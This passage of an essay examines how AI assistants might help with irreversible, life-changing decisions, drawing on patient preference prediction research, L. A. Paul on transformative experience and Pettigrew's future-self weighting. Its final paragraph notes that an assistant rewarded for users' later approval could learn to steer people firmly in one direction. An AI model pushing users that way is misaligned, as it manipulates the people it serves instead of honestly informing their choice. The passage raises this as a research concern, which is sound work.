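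*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* describes a pilot trial that measured regret among people considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer. Average regret was 17.5 out of 100 in the chatbot group and 37.1 in the comparison group. That would be a very large benefit, but the pilot was too small to establish it, and a full trial is planned. Participants were also deciding only about a test, and although nobody can unlearn a genetic result, it leaves later choices about surgery open.

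None of these studies followed patients for years after an irreversible operation to find out whether they were glad they had chosen it. The CREST results suggest that long follow-up matters a lot, because a study that ended after one year would have recorded 2% regret and missed most of the regret that patients eventually reported.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. But *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which relatives misrepresented patients' wishes about a third of the time. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then use the results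 to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. Its models predicted whether 1,811 Swiss survey participants would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The best models were right 70.6% of the time, and all of them were more accurate than the participants' own partners. How impressive this is depends on what share of people want CPR. If 65% do, a model that always predicts yes will be right 65% of the time without using any information about the individual.

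Sim and colleagues tried a more personal approach, in which fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them. They then compared its decisions with their own in five imagined situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about CPR. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Some wanted it to act only with a person's approval, and others saw it as an advocate that could help them explain their wishes to their families while they still could.

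Critics doubt that a language model can predict a patient's medical choices from her writings. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that this is a different task from generating text that resembles what she has written. A model can predict her choices if she has written about treatments, risk or her religious beliefs, but then a doctor could read those passages directly. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea but acknowledges critics' complaints that models can contradict themselves and change their answers depending on how a question is framed.

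All these tests compare a prediction with what people say they want now, which may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. As an illustration, if 30% of people reversed their answer about CPR before they needed it, and a model predicted 70.6% of present answers correctly, with equal accuracy for those who would reverse and those who wouldn't, its predictions would match about 58% of later wishes (0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3). The first term covers correct predictions for people who don't change, and the second covers wrong predictions for people who do. Even a perfect prediction of present answers would match only 70% of later ones.

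Researchers could ask patients who survive CPR whether they were later glad they had it, but only those who recover enough can answer. Someone who would have wanted CPR and didn't get it can't report that the prediction was wrong.

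## Choices that change the person: whether anyone can answer beforehand

The 28-year-old who was considering sterilisation was expecting her third child, so she already knew what raising one was like, which someone deciding whether to have a first child doesn't know. Suppose a 34-year-old teacher asks an AI assistant to help her and her partner make that decision. The assistant can ask about their savings, their jobs and who would get up at night. It can also ask whether she wants a child, and she will probably answer sincerely. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that her answer can't be informed in the way an answer about files or contracts can.

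### Why imagining parenthood may not help

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from the usual advice to people in the teacher's position. Guides for prospective parents tell them to picture themselves in five or ten years, with and without a child, and choose the life that looks better. This is an informal version of the calculation for the walnut tree, and it requires at least an approximate value for each outcome.

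Paul then borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a room without colour. She knows everything science can teach about colour vision, but she has never seen red. When she leaves the room, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether red will delight or terrify her, so she can't say how much seeing it will be worth to her. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" when a person can learn what it is like only by having it.

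According to Paul, having a first child puts people in Mary's position. The teacher has never carried, given birth to or held a child of her own, and Paul thinks nothing else in her life is similar enough to show her what it would be like. Having a child may also be "personally transformative", replacing some of her deepest preferences. She doesn't know whether she will care less about her career or love her partner more. A choice is transformative in the full sense when it both teaches the chooser something she couldn't have imagined and changes what she values.

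Paul concludes that the teacher can't rationally choose to have a child on the basis of what she thinks it will be like. A rough estimate would be enough, but she has no sound basis for one. She might guess correctly by luck, as someone who has never tasted Vegemite might correctly guess that they will love it. Deciding against a child for the same kind of reason is no better, because she would be comparing her present life with one she can't imagine. Cautious rules, such as picking the option with the least bad worst outcome, don't solve the problem either, because she would still have to know how bad each outcome would be.

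Paul objects only to the modern habit of deciding whether to have children by predicting what being a parent would be like for oneself. She doesn't claim that having children is wrong, or that nobody can have a good reason for it. People who wanted an heir, or more help on the farm, had reasons that didn't depend on imagining parenthood.

If Paul is right, an assistant that asks the teacher "Do you want a child?" can learn what she wants now but very little about what being a parent would be worth to her. Examples and explanations could fill such a gap for someone buying hiking boots, but not for the teacher, because she would still lack the experience of being a parent.

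### Big decisions and the missing objector

Paul was building on *Big Decisions* (2006), by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. She compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. She suggests that decision theory likewise suits ordinary decisions, and that very small and very big ones may need separate treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that she considers a big decision "irrevocable" and "core-affecting", because it changes the beliefs and desires that make someone who they are.

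These two features make correction afterwards fail in an unusual way. When Crane lost his database, he still wanted it back and said so within minutes. If the teacher has a child and comes to value different things, she may have no objection, because any objection would have come from the values she held when she decided, and she no longer holds them.

Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all turned into the "boring type" after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy. He now approved of the kind of person he had disapproved of becoming before the birth. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose correctly, and asks who is putting that question, who is answering it, "and on whose behalf".

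Some transformations have no moment at which an assistant could ask for confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a long relationship, which may begin with a smile and a coffee. Dinner isn't a momentous step after coffee, nor is whatever follows dinner. Decades later, each person may have become someone they couldn't have imagined. A confirmation request needs a particular action to approve, and here every action was small and easy to reverse.

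### What other people can tell her

Several philosophers deny that parenthood is as hard to imagine as Mary's first sight of red. According to the encyclopedia, Elizabeth Harman holds that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what being a parent is like. Sharadin points to familiar parts of the experience, such as being short of sleep and money. Amy Kind thinks imagination comes in degrees, so someone who can picture an evening of babysitting can gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

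Paul has replied that if someone's earlier experience was close enough, a first child would not be transformative for that person. This keeps her argument consistent but leaves unclear how many prospective parents it covers. An assistant can at least ask the teacher about her earlier experience. If she raised her brother from when he was two, she has more reason to trust her forecast than someone who has never held a baby.

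Another reply is that she doesn't have to imagine the experience to know it is good. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa give the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a positive experience that nobody can describe. It would be sensible to look. In the same way, the teacher could rely on parents who say having children was worth it.

Parents' reports are much less uniform than that. The studies Paul cites, the latest from 2013, suggest that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives. People whose children have grown up and left report about as much satisfaction as people who never had children. One of the studies found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Paul acknowledges that the evidence is mixed and controversial.

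These surveys also compare parents with other people, but the teacher needs to compare two possible lives of her own. Parents may have differed from childless people before they had children, and no survey can record how satisfied a particular mother would have been without her son. Her own testimony is also limited, because when she says he was worth it, she is judging by values she may have acquired from raising him.

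Paul's deeper objection is that relying on averages would require people to ignore their own feelings. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the statistics are discouraging. Paul finds this decision bizarre. But Sally's longing could be useful evidence if people who long for children tend to be happier as parents than those who don't. Researchers would have to follow both groups to find out, and when Paul wrote, she considered such detailed research to be at an early stage.

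Paul has since begun to study new parents. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which she and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to know whether parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. A parent could feel this strongly and still have predicted quite accurately how much she would value her new life, so the teacher would also need to see how the earlier predictions compare with the later ratings.

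### Putting probabilities on her future values

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had been trying to decide for more than ten years whether to adopt a child when he wrote about the problem. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that a person can be uncertain about her future values in the same way she can be uncertain about the weather. The teacher needs to know how much she might value being a parent and how probable each possibility is, but she doesn't need to know what being a parent is like.

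Pettigrew illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. If the teacher has no reason to think she would differ from them, the expected value of having a child is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, she should stay childless, even though 70% of parents are pleased. But if only 20% valued it at −12 and 70% valued it at 3, the expected value would be 0.7, and she should have the child. The result depends heavily on how many parents are deeply unhappy, and those parents may be reluctant to say so.

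Figures for all parents may also be wrong for her. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses childbirth to explain why. If half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who might decline one can't claim to know that her own chance is 50%. Moss holds that rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge, and a prospective parent may not know which group she belongs to. Pettigrew considers this standard too high, because a justified but imperfect estimate can be more useful than a vague claim that a person knows to be true. He seems right, at least for a decision she can't put off forever.

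Paul also fears that someone who lets statistics settle the matter is no longer making the choice for herself. Pettigrew answers that the figures are evidence about the teacher's own likely values, so using them is unlike copying the majority's opinion on a moral question. This is a good answer if the teacher examines the evidence and decides what to do with it, but Paul's objection would be fair if the assistant did the calculation and just told her that she should stay childless.

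### Whose values should count

Even if the teacher knew exactly how parenthood would change her, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present values or by the ones she would have as a parent. Pettigrew suggests that she think of herself as a group of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group. It uses its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average of how much each self values it.

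His numerical example is about a woman choosing between the police and a job in conservation, but the same numbers work for the teacher. Suppose having a child is worth 2 by her past and present values and 18 by the values she would have as a parent. Staying childless is worth 6 to her at every stage. The weights add up to 1.

| Weight on past self | Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Value of having a child | Value of staying childless |
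|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 6 |

She should have the child if she gives her future self a weight of more than a quarter. The obvious objection, which Pettigrew accepts, is that the method doesn't determine whether she should give it that much. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate article with the same title as his book, he argues that people should give some weight to their future selves, who will live with the decision, and to past selves who made sacrifices for them. But he admits that this "leaves a lot of wiggle room".

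In the book, Pettigrew suggests that people give more weight to the selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. This is awkward for a transformative choice, because the more parenthood would change the teacher's values, the less weight her future self would get. If she lowered that weight from 0.3 to 0.2 because she expected a greater change, the value of having a child would fall from 6.8 to 5.2 and the recommendation would switch from yes to no, even though the child would still be worth 18 to her once she had it.

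The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two more objections from Paul. The first is that the method treats the teacher's future self as another person whose interests she has to consider, when the difficulty was how to see that self as her own. The second is that values may not be comparable across such different selves. For example, if one unit on the parent's scale is worth only half a unit on the teacher's present scale, the 18 becomes 9, and her future self needs a weight of more than 57% before having the child is the better choice. Pettigrew has proposed ways to put different selves on one scale, but whether any of them succeeds is an open question.

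An assistant could work out the answer for any set of weights. It could also ask the teacher how much weight to give her future self, but only her present self could reply.

### What an assistant could offer besides questions

An assistant may be more useful here as a source of evidence. It could look for reports from people who resembled the teacher before they had children, including those who regret it, and from people who stayed childless. She should see the whole range of outcomes, because she couldn't tell from an average how many people were very unhappy. Reports from several points in time would help too, since parents of a newborn and parents of a ten-year-old have different complaints.

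It could also suggest that she and her partner look after a friend's baby for a week, nights included, as a partial trial. They could learn how they treat each other after four hours' sleep, which they would otherwise have to guess. The trial would still leave out much of what matters, and Paul would object that other people's children can't teach her what having her own is like.

Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin, because people often discover what they are hoping for while it is in the air. The assistant could toss one for the teacher and ask how she felt before it landed. She might learn more from this than from a direct question, as the tenant learned what she wanted by reading a letter she disliked. But a coin toss can reveal only a hope she has now. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing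 such choices have any preferences to base the decision on. If the teacher feels nothing as the coin falls, she may not have a preference.

Paul has proposed that people facing an unknown experience should instead ask whether they want to discover what it is like. The teacher may be able to answer that, since she doesn't need to imagine parenthood to know whether she is curious about it or wants to find out who she would become. Pettigrew objects that this tells her to ignore how good or bad the experience will be, which is what she wanted to know. He has a point, because curiosity may be a good enough reason to taste a strange fruit, but it seems a weak reason to have a child, who will need care long after the teacher's curiosity is satisfied.

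Waiting is less useful to the teacher than it was to the homeowner, who could sit under her tree for another summer. In another year the teacher will learn more about her job and her relationship, but nothing about being a mother. She may also find it harder to conceive. The assistant could suggest that she ask a doctor how much time she probably has, so that she doesn't end up childless by putting off the decision.

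If she decides to have a child, the assistant can help her keep other decisions open. She might take leave instead of resigning, and rent a house near her parents before buying one. She can't return to being someone who has never had a child, but she can still decide about the job and the house with her new values.

### Liking what cannot be changed

All of this assumes that an assistant should try to match the later wish. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, gives some reason to doubt that. In 2002, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported experiments with photography students who were choosing which of their prints to keep. Some could change their minds after choosing and others couldn't. The students predicted that this would make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked their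 prints less.

In a further experiment, Gilbert and Ebert found that the chance to change one's mind interferes with the mental processes that normally make people happier with a decision after they make it. Most participants wanted that chance, so people don't seem to anticipate this effect.

If the same thing happens with larger decisions, it creates a problem for anyone who judges a choice by how the chooser feels later, because some of the chooser's satisfaction would come from the choice being final. A cancellation window would then make the average buyer slightly less content, even though it would save a few buyers from serious mistakes.

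Whether a window for reversing a choice is worth having depends partly on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finality raises the satisfaction of each of 100 buyers by 1 point, and that a window would remove this gain but let five of them escape a mistake. If each mistake would have lowered satisfaction by 40 points, the window saves 200 points and loses 100. If each would have lowered it by only 4, the window saves 20 and still loses 100. A choice between two photographs is probably like the second case, and buying an annuity is more like the first. The experiments don't show how much finality adds to satisfaction with an annuity, let alone with a child.

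People also tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings, and for how long. Psychologists call this impact bias. A person who imagines losing a job may think of the loss and forget that she will still have friends, meals and weekends. She may also underestimate how well she will adapt. The teacher could make this mistake about both the sleepless nights and the joy.

She can know about impact bias and still not know how to correct for it. Suppose she expects a gain of 8 and a loss of 10 from having a child, and decides against it. Her decision is a mistake if the true figures are 6 and 3, but correct if they are 2 and 5. She exaggerated both the gain and the loss either way, so the right choice depends on how much she exaggerated each.

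Adaptation can also make later contentment a poor measure of how well someone chose. A woman who couldn't have the child she wanted may be content at 60, but that doesn't show she lost nothing. An assistant that cared only about how she felt at 60 would have had little reason to help her at 34.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often justify a decision by saying they will be glad of it afterwards. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines cases in which this is true but is not a good reason to act. Pettigrew presents a related case, in which a woman called Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk.

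If Deborah conceives now, she will love her child and won't wish she had waited, because waiting would have given her a different child. So she can truthfully say, "If I become pregnant now, I'll be glad I did." But this is a terrible argument for not waiting, because her gladness will come from an attachment that doesn't exist until she has made the choice, and she would be just as glad of the other child. When she decides, she has a strong reason to wait and no attachment to weigh against it.

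Harman and Pettigrew agree that Deborah should wait. They disagree about more ordinary cases, such as a person who goes for a run instead of watching a film because she will be glad of it later. Harman accepts that reasoning. Pettigrew rejects it because it depends on whether, after running, she will prefer having run to having watched the film. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare how much she will value the run if she runs with how much she will value the film if she watches it, and that her present values should count as well.

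He shows the difference with two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. With the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and is then served the chocolate ice cream. She will wish she were eating chocolate if she picks the first menu, and be glad she isn't eating sorbet if she picks the second. The first menu is still clearly better, because she gets something she loves.

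Pettigrew probably judges the runner too harshly. Going for a run doesn't usually change what people value, so if she would be glad of the run afterwards, she would probably also regret the film. That makes her prediction a useful shortcut. It stops working when the choice itself makes the person glad, as it would for Deborah and might for the teacher.

As with the homeowner, who might come to love either the light or the shade, answer accuracy (q) is no guide if the teacher would be equally glad of whichever choice she made. A person may also regret whichever choice she makes. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Neither answer can match her later wish, so q is 0. Her assistant couldn't fix this by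 doing the opposite of what she said, because she would regret that too.

### When a later wish deserves less weight

Sometimes a person has good reason to act against a wish they know they will have later. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign up now for a scheme that will give 10% of his pension to effective charities, and he can't withdraw later. He wants to sign up, but expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. An assistant that served only his later wish would refuse to sign him up. Pettigrew thinks he should go ahead, because his values at retirement will be so different from the ones he holds today. Someone could reasonably reply that the retired Fernando will be the one living on the smaller pension.

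It matters why the wish changes. The translator who deleted an old draft later wished she had kept it, because a client had accused her of a mistake. If she had known that would happen, she would have wanted to keep the draft from the start. A later wish of this kind deserves a lot of weight. If Fernando's loyalties shift but he learns nothing new about charities or his children, his change of heart doesn't show that he was wrong before. A new parent usually changes in both ways at once. She learns what it is like to have a child and comes to care about different things, and even she may not be able to tell how much of her new opinion comes from each.

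This makes users' later approval a poor test of an assistant's advice about such choices. Suppose an assistant encourages 100 undecided people to have a child, and 90 of those who become parents say ten years later that they are glad. Another assistant discourages 100 similar people, and 90 of those who remain childless are glad of that. Both developers could report 90% approval, but the teacher couldn't use either figure to decide which assistant to listen to. A developer who rewarded an assistant for later approval could end up training it to push people firmly in either direction.
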